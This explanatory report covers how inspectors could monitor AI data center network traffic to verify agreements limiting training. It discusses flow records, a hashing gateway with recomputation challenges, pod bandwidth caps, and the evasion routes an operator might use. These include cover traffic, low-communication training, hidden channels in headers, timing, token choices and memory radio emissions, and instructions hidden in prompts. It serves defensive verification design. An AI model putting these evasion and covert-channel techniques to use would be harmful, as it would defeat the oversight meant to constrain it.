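# What inspectors could see of an AI data center's network traffic, from the border router to the chip

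## The networks inside an AI data center and what inspectors want from them

Network monitoring is one of several proposed ways to check what an AI data center is doing. It suits an agreement that allows the data center's operator to serve existing AI models to users but restricts the training of new ones. Serving and training use the same accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic), so an inspector learns little by counting chips. But accelerators usually exchange far more data when they train a model than when they answer users. Someone who records traffic at the right place in the building might therefore be able to tell the two apart, and some monitoring designs might do this without reading the model, the training data or the users' messages.

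*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It proposes that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. If an agreement bars large training runs, inspectors could also check that the links between groups of chips are too slow to support one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists six largely independent layers of verification: network taps, which copy the traffic on a link for inspection; security features inside the chips; sensors that measure things like power draw; whistleblower programs; interviews with staff; and national intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance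 this way, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

As of December 2026, no known international agreement gives inspectors this access. In July, the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China was a 2024 statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Their September summit added a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.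 In the United States, six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes those pledges as voluntary, and they give foreign inspectors no right to enter a server hall.

### The layout

Data center traffic is either external ("north-south"), passing between the building and the outside world, or internal ("east-west"), passing between machines inside it. AI sites spread this traffic over several networks. A blueprint from the vendor Juniper Networks, *AI Data Center Network with Juniper Apstra, AMD GPUs, Broadcom NIC* (2025), describes three networks. Users and administrators start jobs and collect results over the front-end network. The storage network carries training data and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, between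 the storage systems and the GPUs. The compute network connects the GPU servers to one another. Each network has its own two tiers of switches. Leaf switches connect servers to the network, and spine switches connect the leaf switches.

The links inside a rack are much faster than these. In the GB200 design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a rack holds 72 GPUs, and a short-range link called NVLink gives each of them 1.8 terabytes per second to the others. Data bound for another rack leaves through a network card, for which NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies 400-gigabit links, or 50 gigabytes per second each way. Bandwidth therefore drops well over tenfold at the edge of the rack. Engineers try to keep the parts of a calculation that exchange the most data inside a pod, a group of accelerators joined by very fast links. A pod can be one rack, or several thousand chips in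 some of Google's machines.

| Network | What it joins | What crosses it | Capacity in NVIDIA's GB200 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-rack links | GPUs in one rack | Pieces of a single calculation | 1.8 TB/s per GPU |
| Compute | Racks | Gradients and other intermediate results | 400 Gb/s per link |
| Storage | GPU servers and storage systems | Training data, weights, saved copies of a model | 12.8 Tb/s per group of eight racks |
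| Front-end | Servers, administrators, the border router | Prompts, answers, commands | At least 200 Gb/s at the border |

A slow management network also connects to the service port of nearly every device. It normally carries no AI workload traffic, but it is a path between machines, so a complete monitoring scheme has to cover it.

Some sites don't keep these networks physically separate. NVIDIA runs storage and front-end traffic over the same Ethernet switches and separates them in software, and Cisco also combines them in its design for NVIDIA's GB300 machines. On shared switches, an inspector can tell the two apart only by the address labels on the data. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these labels are weaker evidence of what a wire is for than the wire's position.

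### One request and one training step

When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot, it travels over the internet and enters the data center through the border router. Front-end switches carry it to a scheduling server, which picks a pod with a free copy of the model. The prompt then goes through the front-end switches to a network card in one of that pod's servers. Software turns the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and sends them to the GPUs.

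A large model does not fit on one GPU. Each GPU in the pod holds a slice of the model, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results over the in-rack links for every token of the answer. Nearly all of that traffic stays inside the pod, although some operators split the work on one answer between machines and move the KV cache, the model's stored intermediate results, between them. The answer leaves one token at a time along the same path the prompt took in. Cankaya counts about 250 bytes per token in a common streaming format, nearly all of it labels and punctuation around a word or part of a word.

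A training step uses the compute network much more heavily. A large run typically keeps many copies of the model, each on its own pod, and feeds each copy different text. In each step, the GPUs of a pod run a batch of text through their copy, compare its predictions with the real text, and compute the gradients, which give the direction and size of a change to each weight that would improve the prediction. The pods then have to combine their gradients, in an exchange called gradient synchronization, because otherwise the copies would become different models.

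A network card reads gradients out of a GPU's memory and sends them to a leaf switch. The leaf switch passes them to a spine switch, which passes them to a leaf switch that serves another rack. Data moving between larger blocks of racks also goes through a higher tier of core switches. At the receiving end, a network card writes the gradients into the memory of another GPU, which adds its own. The combined result travels back over the same kind of route, every copy of the model applies the same update, and the next training step begins.

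Training text makes up very little of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart worked through the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights that was trained on pods of 128 GPUs. In each step, a pod took in about 278 kilobytes of text, then sent about 810 gigabytes of gradients and received as much back.

### How large the difference is

A more recent estimate uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a MIRI project, start from one gradient per weight and two bytes per gradient:

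671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes per step.

Each copy of the model sends that much and receives that much. With a step every ten seconds, which they take as a reasonable order of magnitude, the flow in both directions together averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, and they round it down to 10¹¹. For serving they take a node of 72 GPUs, at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, and two bytes per token:

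72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times the traffic, and a small two-node experiment by the same authors gave a gap of the same order of magnitude. Copies of a model in the same training run must exchange data to keep every weight identical, while copies that serve users don't need to, because the answer to one user does not depend on the answer to another.

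Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama show an even wider gap. They put gradient traffic at 131 gigabytes per second in each direction and incoming tokens at 85 kilobytes per second, a ratio of 1.5 million. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from serving speed. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 310 tokens per second per GPU, from Meta's 2024 paper, while the later estimate allows 10,000. Faster serving increases token traffic and narrows the gap, so a threshold that an agreement fixes in one year may be wrong a few years later.

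The two-byte token is also a questionable assumption, because an inspector would find such a compact code only where the operator has agreed to use it. If the same 72 GPUs sent every token in Cankaya's 250-byte wrapper, they would put out 180 megabytes per second, and the gap would shrink from about 100,000-fold to about 1,500-fold. That is still large, but whether software adds the wrapper inside or outside the monitored link changes the gap an inspector would see by two orders of magnitude.

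The estimate also covers only training that changes every weight and synchronizes whole copies of the model. An operator could instead split a single model across pods by layers, so that the links between pods carry each token's intermediate results rather than gradients. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart's formula puts this traffic at about 30,000 times the bytes of the bare tokens, compared with 1.5 million times for gradients. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, consists largely of generating those attempts, which is ordinary serving work. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights, has small gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that limits on traffic may not stop either reinforcement learning or LoRA. The comparison also fails while a compliant operator loads a model onto a pod, because the full weights move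 at once, though in only one direction.

### Low-communication training

The most direct threat to the comparison comes from training methods that send less data. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500, before the groups average their changes. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step divides the average traffic by 100. Operators can also compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without hurting results when fine-tuning existing models. They multiply the two savings, warning that this is rough, and judge that a 10,000-fold reduction is likely to be possible. The evidence they cite came from small models. At 150 million weights, synchronizing every 500 steps had almost no effect on results. At 1.1 billion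 weights, synchronizing every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than the ordinary method, and every 500 steps gave worse results still.

A 10,000-fold reduction would cut the 671-billion-weight model's training traffic to about 27 megabytes per second. This is nearly twenty times what a serving node needs for compact tokens, but only about a seventh of what the same node would send with every token in its wrapper. A byte count would therefore still reveal the training on a link that normally carries compact tokens, but on a link full of wrapped tokens the inspector would have to look at timing, direction or content.

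### What to ask of a vantage point

A vantage point is the place in the network where an inspector observes traffic, together with what the instrument there records. Its usefulness depends on which links it covers, how fine its time resolution is, whether it records metadata or content, and who controls the instrument.

The traffic an instrument can record depends on where it sits in the network. All external traffic crosses the border, so a few instruments there can record it. Internal traffic may go only partway up the network. Two GPUs in one rack can exchange data without a spine switch, so an instrument on the spine links would miss it. Instruments closer to the chips would record more of this traffic, but they would have to cover more devices. Cisco's layout for 4,608 GPUs has 72 spine switches and 256 leaves, and some links inside a rack are copper, which a simple optical tap cannot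 copy. Cankaya gives the extreme case of Google's pods, which can exceed 9,000 accelerators. An entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending a gradient over the links between pods. Baker and colleagues see the same trade-off. Tapping everything that AI chips exchange would require redesigning proprietary hardware next to the chips or in the same package, while taps further out cover a smaller share of the traffic and may serve better as a supplement to other checks.

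Timing matters because synchronization comes in bursts. If each of 72 GPUs has its own 400-gigabit link, the group can send 1.34 terabytes in a little under half a second, and the links can then sit nearly idle until the next ten-second step is done. A counter read every second would show that burst, but an hourly reading would give only a total, which would be the same if the traffic were steady. If the GPUs synchronize only once every 100 steps, the bursts come about 17 minutes apart, so an inspector also has to watch long enough to see them.

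Metadata means the sizes, times and addresses of transmissions, without their contents. It exposes few secrets, and the operator can keep its data encrypted. But metadata is coarse, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that an inspector cannot use a limit on traffic volume to determine which of two models is serving users. Inspectors can determine this from the content of the traffic, and they don't have to receive that content from the instrument in readable form. In Cankaya's design, the instrument records a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that in practice only the original data will reproduce, and the operator keeps the original. The inspector can later pick a hash, have the operator feed the matching data into a secured cluster, and rerun the declared model there to see whether it yields the recorded answer. This check, called recomputation, requires the operator to store what it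 sent and, where the traffic was encrypted, supply the keys.

An operator who controls the monitoring device could fake its readings and make the inspection worthless. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype runs as software on the operator's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". If the inspector controls the device instead, the inspector could use it to spy, since it has access to every message in the data center. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides vet, with random samples taken apart and hard limits on what the device may transmit. Cankaya would have the inspector supply the device and let the operator tap its output. The operator could then recompute every hash that leaves the building and confirm that nothing else was sent.

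### What cover costs the operator

An operator can try to disguise training as serving by padding its real traffic with extra bytes or delays, or by generating cover traffic that makes the forbidden work resemble permitted serving. Both methods burden the operator, and the inspector aims to choose vantage points where both burdens are heavy. The burden can take four forms.

Extra bytes are usually the cheapest thing to add, as long as the links have room. They are of limited help in disguising training, because training already produces too much traffic and padding can only add more. They can fill the quiet stretches between bursts or inflate the serving traffic that an inspector treats as normal. If the operator must keep the original of every hashed message, it must also pay to store the padding.

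Delay is a bigger problem for the operator. If it sends gradients slowly enough to pass for tokens, its accelerators may have to wait for them. Scher and Thiergart give a simple example in which a training step that takes about six seconds takes sixty if exchanging the gradients needs a minute, so the run lasts ten times as long. Low-communication training matters so much to inspectors because it is designed to avoid this waiting.

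If the inspector can rerun samples, the operator can't pass by sending random bytes formatted as answers, because they will fail recomputation. The operator has to run the declared model on the declared prompts, and accelerators busy with that cannot train. A hidden training run that gives up half its chip time to honest serving needs twice as many chips or twice as long.

The operator needs new hardware to create a path that the instruments do not cover, such as an undeclared cable or a radio link out of the pod. (Scher and Thiergart suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio.) The equipment may be cheap for a state. Exposure is the bigger problem, because people have to buy, install and maintain the equipment where cameras or visiting inspectors may find it, and any of those people may reveal it.

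The slowdown factor puts most of this into one number. It is the GPU-hours that a hidden training run needs under observation, divided by the GPU-hours that the same run would need unobserved:

slowdown factor = GPU-hours under observation ÷ GPU-hours unobserved.

GPU-hours include all the time a run ties up chips, whether they are idle or busy, so delay and additional computation both raise the factor. Padding raises it only when the extra bytes make accelerators wait. The factor excludes new hardware, which needs a separate entry. At a factor of 2, a run that would occupy 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would take 180 days, or need 20,000 GPUs to finish in 90. At a factor of 100, it would take almost 25 years, or need a million GPUs to finish in 90 days.

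Scher and Thiergart chose their proposed limits with the aim of slowing training by a factor of about 100, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin also treat as prohibitive. A factor of 2 is probably not prohibitive. Scher and Thiergart consider an operator that halves its chips' activity during training so that power readings resemble those of serving, and they doubt that doubling the training time would deter a determined state. The slowdown needed for deterrence, somewhere between 2 and 100, depends on how many chips the operator has and how long it can wait. Deterrence also depends on the size of the run, because limits on traffic between pods don't slow the training of a model small enough to fit inside one pod, where all its gradients stay.

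## The border: flow records compared with a hashing gateway

The border needs fewer instruments than any other vantage point, but it is also the furthest from the chips. What inspectors can learn there depends mostly on what the instruments record. Border routers can already produce flow records, which list the addresses that exchanged data and the number of bytes they sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would instead hash every message, so that inspectors could later demand the original and rerun the computation behind it. So far the device exists only as a design and a small software simulation.

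### Flow records

IPFIX is the internet standard for exporting flow records. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass one point in a network during some interval and share certain properties. These are typically the source and destination addresses, the port number at each end (ports tell apart the programs running at one address) and the transport protocol. Together they identify one direction of one connection. The router counts the packets and bytes in the flow and sends the totals to a collecting server. Records in NetFlow, Cisco's format for the same job, also hold timestamps, a priority label and the router interfaces where the packets entered and left, according to the Network Working Group's specification.

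For a chatbot answer of 400 tokens, a flow record might show the two addresses and ports, start and end times twenty seconds apart, about 400 packets and a little over 100 kilobytes. It would not show whether the data was an answer, part of a trained model or random numbers.

Encryption changes flow records very little. TLS, the encryption used for secure web pages, hides the prompt and the answer, but routers need the packet headers to deliver traffic, so addresses, ports, sizes and times stay readable. The inspector loses detail if the operator bundles many users' connections into one encrypted tunnel between its own sites, because the router then records only a single large flow between two company machines.

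The router belongs to the operator, so an inspector would do better to generate the same records from a separate tap on the border links.

### How much traffic serving should produce

To make use of byte totals, an inspector needs to know how much traffic a data center ought to send if its chips are serving users. Cankaya estimated this in April 2026 for a unit of 32 servers with 256 of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The speeds come from DeepSeek, which has published figures for its own service. DeepSeek has some servers process prompts and others write answers, in a ratio of 4 to 18, which in a unit of 32 comes to about 6 and 26. Each server that writes answers produces about 14,800 tokens per second:

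26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second.

With each token in its 250-byte wrapper, the unit sends out

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 Gb/s.

A facility with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units, so about 600 Gb/s leaves the facility. Two 400-gigabit links could carry that, the same number that a single pair of GPUs uses on the compute network. Only about 11 Gb/s comes in. The six servers that process prompts in each unit take about 442,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 megabytes per second at four characters per token.

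Cankaya describes the figure as the minimum traffic for a site whose chips are all busy serving. Software updates, logs and file transfers add to it, but he had no data on how much. Operators can reduce the total by sending several tokens in one wrapper, while faster chips increase it. At the 10,000 tokens per second per GPU that the MIRI traffic estimate allows, the same site would send about 4 Tb/s. In Cankaya's own tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, but wrapping every token separately inflates text by a similar order of magnitude, so images matter less than that ratio suggests.

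### What training looks like from the border

When pods in the same building exchange gradients, the data never reaches a border router. A training run inside one building could therefore move terabytes every few seconds without creating any flow records at the border.

The border would see the inputs and the result, and both are small. The finished weights of a 405-billion-weight model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 600 Gb/s, that is about eleven seconds of normal serving traffic. If the operator spread the transfer over a day, it would add 75 Mb/s, or one part in 8,000. (A cap on external bandwidth would make such a transfer easier to notice, since it would take up a larger share of the permitted traffic.)

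Training spread over several sites is an exception, because the gradients have to cross the border. If two sites train the 671-billion-weight model together and exchange 1.34 terabytes in each direction at every ten-second step, the traffic is about 1,070 Gb/s each way. That is nearly twice the outgoing traffic of serving and almost a hundred times the incoming traffic. If the sites synchronize only every 100 steps, the average falls to about 11 Gb/s, which would raise outgoing traffic by less than 2% but double incoming traffic. Inspectors could therefore spot multi-site training more easily in the incoming traffic, because serving brings in much less data than it sends out.

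With the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart consider likely, only about 0.1 Gb/s would remain, too little to stand out in either total. The addresses would still show that two data centers exchange data regularly. That alone is weak evidence, since companies routinely copy models and user data between sites, but an agreement could require operators to declare such links and explain what they carry.

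### Why metadata is cheap to imitate here

Flow records do let the inspector make one useful check, comparing a site's outgoing traffic with its number of chips. If a site with 200,000 GPUs sends out only 60 Gb/s, either it sends its answers in fewer bytes than Cankaya assumed or most of its chips are not serving users.

The check is easy to defeat because the records contain nothing that links bytes to computation. Suppose an operator trains on nine-tenths of its chips and serves users with the rest. It then has to fake 540 Gb/s of outgoing traffic, and it can do so with random bytes, which look the same as answers once encrypted. Cankaya and colleagues cite Google's edge network, where one ordinary server handles 37 Gb/s with hardly any load on its processor. At that speed, a site with about 25,000 GPU servers would need only fifteen ordinary servers to supply the missing traffic. The operator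 would also have to organize outside recipients whose connections resemble those of customers. None of this uses accelerators or makes them wait, so it adds almost nothing to the slowdown factor.

### One answer passes through the gateway

The Secure Gateway Device is meant to make the operator account for every byte that leaves the data center. Its designers reason that an operator who runs hidden work has to get the results out of the building. The operator can't do that if all traffic passes through the gateway and the operator can be made to explain any piece of it as part of declared work. The gateway does not prevent the hidden work itself.

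When a GPU server sends an answer, the packets first reach a component called an active warden, which rewrites traffic as it passes. It replaces every header field that the operator could choose freely. For example, a data center that opens an outgoing connection picks its source port from about 28,000 numbers, so each choice could carry nearly 15 bits of a hidden message. The warden substitutes a random port and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right machine. It also sets unused padding bits to zero. Because the gaps between packets could carry a message too, it briefly holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.

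Another component then hashes the contents of the packets, excluding the headers. It computes one hash for each fixed number of packets and sends only the hash to the inspector, over a separate fiber, while the answer goes on to the user. In Cankaya's April design, the instrument timestamped each hash. In the newer design, the inspector and the operator each record when they receive the hash, because a dishonest device could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp.

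The hashing component does not detect where one answer ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the first answer is 120 tokens long and the second is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the second hash, together with whatever follows. The operator therefore has to store the traffic along with an index that links each hash to its prompts and answers.

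### From a hash to a verdict

Weeks or months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, describes the rest of the process. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own data center, along with the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the GPUs processed together. The group has at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The operator trusts one, the inspector another and a third party a third.

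Each cluster reassembles the messages, hashes them and compares the result with the hash on record. It then runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and checks whether it gives the same answer. Finally, it checks that the work complies with the agreement, for example that the model is on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, that result may be only the hashes the inspector asked about.

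A challenge can go wrong in three ways, which call for different responses:

- The operator can't produce data that matches the hash. It has then failed outright.
- The data match the hash, but the model gives a different answer. The operator may have lied about the model or the work, or there may be a technical fault, so the inspector has to investigate.
- The clusters disagree with one another. No result comes out, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

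The cover traffic from the flow-record example would fail at the second of these points. The operator could store its random bytes and produce them on demand, and their hash would match, but the declared model would not generate them. Text from a smaller model would also fail, because different weights give different tokens. Generating cover traffic that passes therefore takes accelerator time away from the hidden training run.

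The inspector can get by with few challenges. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 challenges, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the site is. At 150 tokens per hash, those challenges cover 480,000 tokens, which a 256-GPU unit generates in a little over one second. Rerunning them takes more computation than generating those tokens alone, because the clusters must also process the prompts and any earlier tokens. The inspector would need about 30,000 challenges for a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in ten thousand.

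Even a perfect score would not rule out two kinds of cheating. First, a rerun confirms that the declared model gives this answer to this prompt, but the operator might have stored the answer earlier. Inspectors should therefore also look for prompts that recur suspiciously often. Second, the operator might run hidden work on chips that the declared work leaves idle. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful challenges would show that the operator had no computing time left for hidden work, but this is true only if the declared work fills the chips. If the operator declares that 40% of the chips are busy, every answer could be genuine while the other 60% train a model. Inspectors would have to compare the verified output with what the hardware could have produced, and account for the difference.

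### How each side checks the other's device

The inspector supplies the hashing component, which handles all the operator's business secrets. The operator supplies some of the other parts and has the most to gain from weakening them. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a processor that both trust, so the design relies on optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fiber that send part of the light down a second path. A splitter has no electronics to tamper with, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

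One splitter, on the fiber that carries the hashes to the inspector, gives the operator a copy to check. The hashing component could still signal through the timing of the hashes, so the operator is allowed to add a device that resends them on a regular schedule. Another splitter, behind that device, lets the inspector's side confirm that the operator hasn't changed any hashes.

The warden's random numbers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore contributes a number, and both commit to their numbers before either side reveals its own. The device then combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, and both sides can watch the outgoing packets to check that the warden used that result.

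Hashes can also reveal content if each one covers too little of it. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector who received a separate hash for each token could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, hashing as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware, could recover likely sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per wrapper, or computing each hash over about a hundred packets. A smaller leak would remain in the room where the reruns take place. If the inspector's cluster faked a disagreement, the missing result would reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

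### Where encryption ends and who holds the keys

Recomputation needs readable data, so it matters where the encryption ends. In April, Cankaya wrote that TLS usually ends at the AI company's edge servers, outside the data center, so traffic at the building's boundary is often readable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that it arrives encrypted, because modern companies also encrypt the links between their own sites. Both accounts can be true if the user's TLS connection ends at the edge server and the company re-encrypts the traffic before sending it to the building. An inspector would have to find out which arrangement a given site uses.

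In the standard layout of the 2026 design, a machine just inside the building removes the company's encryption, and the gateway sits behind it, where the traffic is readable. Because the decrypting machine is outside the gateway, inspectors must make sure that no accelerators are connected on that side.

Some operators keep the traffic encrypted all the way to the GPU servers. The gateway then hashes the encrypted traffic, and the operator stores each session's key with the data. Once a session ends, its key no longer protects live traffic, so the operator can give it to the verification clusters. An operator that picked its own keys could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly, like the warden's random numbers.

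This doesn't work for trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip whose contents and keys even the machine's owner can't read. If a session key exists only inside such an area and disappears after the session, the operator can't explain its own traffic. Inspectors and operators would have to agree either to leave the monitored links unencrypted or to put a device on those links that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic. NVIDIA is extending this kind of protection across its products, but according to Cankaya, most frontier AI hardware still runs on unencrypted internal networks.

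### What the gateway would cost

To be on the safe side, Cankaya's April estimate assumes a hundred times the expected traffic, or 60 Tb/s for the 200,000-GPU facility. This fills 150 links of 400 gigabits. Each link needs two optical transceivers at $450 and one FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, at $5,000:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an xAI data center of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would come to about 0.01% of the facility's cost. The parts estimate leaves out guards, installation and the additional components that let each side check the other.

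Storage would probably cost more than the instrument. For a site half as large, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives at early-2026 prices. They call this a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes a full wrapper for every token and no compression. Even at that bound, the drives would cost less than 1% as much as the data center.

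Most of the parts are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 FPGA devices, and researchers at Rice University turned a programmable switch into a warden that can handle 100 Gb/s. Hashing at full speed may be harder than the price list suggests. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports tests on a server with 32 processor cores. The server could hash nearly 400 Gb/s with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but with packets of 512 bytes or fewer, no algorithm kept up with the incoming data. The most common kind of packet at the border contains a single token and its wrapper and is 200 to 300 bytes long, which is in the range where the server fell behind. Sending several tokens together would help, and FPGAs might too, though Amodo has not yet tested them.

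The two kinds of algorithm that reached full speed with 1,500-byte packets also depend on a secret key. In the gateway design, the operator must be able to recompute every hash, so it would have to know the key. Anyone who has the key to one of them, AES-GMAC, can construct different messages with the same hash, which would let an operator swap stored data after it had been hashed. BLAKE3, the keyless algorithm in the test, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

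### How much could still leak out

No gateway can stop every hidden bit, so what matters is how much data an operator needs to smuggle out and how much it can. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second. To extract hidden work equal to 0.1% of this output, an operator has to send out 100,000 tokens per second, which takes 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s in a compact code of 16 to 32 bits per token.

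An operator could put such messages in any data the inspector can't predict. A model's answer follows from the prompt, but the temperature of a chip or the exact nanosecond of an event does not, and an operator could vary such readings to encode a message. An agreement could require summaries instead of raw readings, fix the format and order of every message, and limit how often machines report. With traffic normalized in this way, Cankaya estimates that roughly 100 bit/s would be left, at least 16,000 times too little. At that rate, sending out the 405-billion-weight model would take about 2,000 years. He calls these numbers "informed guesses at best", since he had no data on what crosses the border of an AI data center. In the later working paper, he still lists as an open question whether operators could account for all of their outgoing traffic, much of which has nothing to do with training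 or serving.

The 2026 gateway paper arrives at a much larger figure for one channel, the model's own answers. Its estimates for what remains after the warden has done its work are as follows:

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among tokens that a rerun would accept | 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs | Exact recomputation |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high, no figure | A fixed order |
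| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1.9 kbit/s on a 100-gigabit link | A fixed number per connection |
| Point at which a "failed" answer breaks off | About 1 kbit per day for 200,000 GPUs | Checks for unusual failure rates |

The first channel exists because GPUs round their results. They add many numbers in parallel, and changing the order of addition changes the last digits, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. If inspectors accept these small mismatches, the operator gets a small choice at some tokens. Rinberg and colleagues, whose measurements the gateway paper uses, found that less than 0.5% of a token's capacity of about 17 bits remains usable after a rerun, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. In Cankaya's 100,000-GPU example, this adds up to 10 Mbit/s, three to six times what the operator needs. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the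 site is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Even so, the figure of 100 bit/s can hold only if inspectors reproduce answers exactly.

Inspectors may be able to reproduce a model's outputs exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA GPUs and got identical results down to the last bit whenever the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets parallel additions finish in random order. Different software fixed this for the model he examined closely. Of these conditions, only the batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together) changes during normal operation, so an operator would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program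 that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would not need the same chips. He validated it on a model with 4 billion weights but has not yet optimized it for speed, so using it on frontier models will take more engineering.

Exact reruns could also expose undeclared work that an operator adds to a batch, because batch size affects rounding. To detect it, the inspector would need the model's intermediate values as well as its answers. Some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results in the experiments, so the method would miss some cases.

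An operator might also bypass the gateway. In April, Cankaya considered radio signals from computer memory negligible, at about 1,000 bit/s over three meters. A month later, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cited an experiment that reached 100,000 bit/s through a 15-centimeter concrete wall with ordinary memory chips. Hidden equipment could send millions of bits per second through power lines or metal structures. To hold leaks to a few kilobits per second, MIRI proposes metal enclosures, jammers, power filters and surprise inspections. These would cost about 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the monitored racks, at least ten times the relative cost of the border instruments. At 5 kbit/s, leaking a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

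An operator could break an agreement that restricts training without smuggling the model's weights out of the building. Instructions can enter hidden in ordinary prompts, which the gateway records but does not rewrite, and 100 bit/s is more than enough to report back that a run has succeeded. The operator could not serve the new model through the gateway without failing recomputation, but could use it inside the building or keep it until the agreement ends. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend combining the gateway with checks on how the chips spend their time, including taps on the internal network.

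## A bandwidth cap on each pod's uplink

A pod's uplink is the connection between the pod and the rest of the data center. When pods train a model together, their gradients have to cross it, even if they never reach the border. A device on the uplink can record this traffic and can also limit it by holding data back once the pod has used up an agreed allowance. If the allowance is enough for serving but far too small for gradients, an operator can still start a forbidden training run, but it will take too long to be worthwhile. The cap works without the inspector having to recognize training, read messages or rerun computations.

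### From the Fixed Set to a retrofit

The idea comes from work on export controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND looked for features that might allow the United States to exempt powerful chips from its controls. One was the "Fixed Set", a group of chips with fast links to one another and very little bandwidth to anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that each chip would connect only to the others in its set and would stop working if it detected an added chip or altered firmware. It also describes a looser version in which a regulator could change the cap later. Chips in large clusters often fail, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements. A few compromised devices could defeat the scheme by carrying averaged gradients from one set to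 another.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the network equipment. Their version works with chips already in use, but inspectors need physical access to the building. Gradients in their Llama example took 131 gigabytes per second, and to set the cap they assumed that low-communication training could cut this 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. A cap at a hundredth of that rate would slow the run about 100-fold. Serving needed 85 kilobytes per second, so they chose a round number above that of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 Mb/s, for a pod of 128 GPUs.

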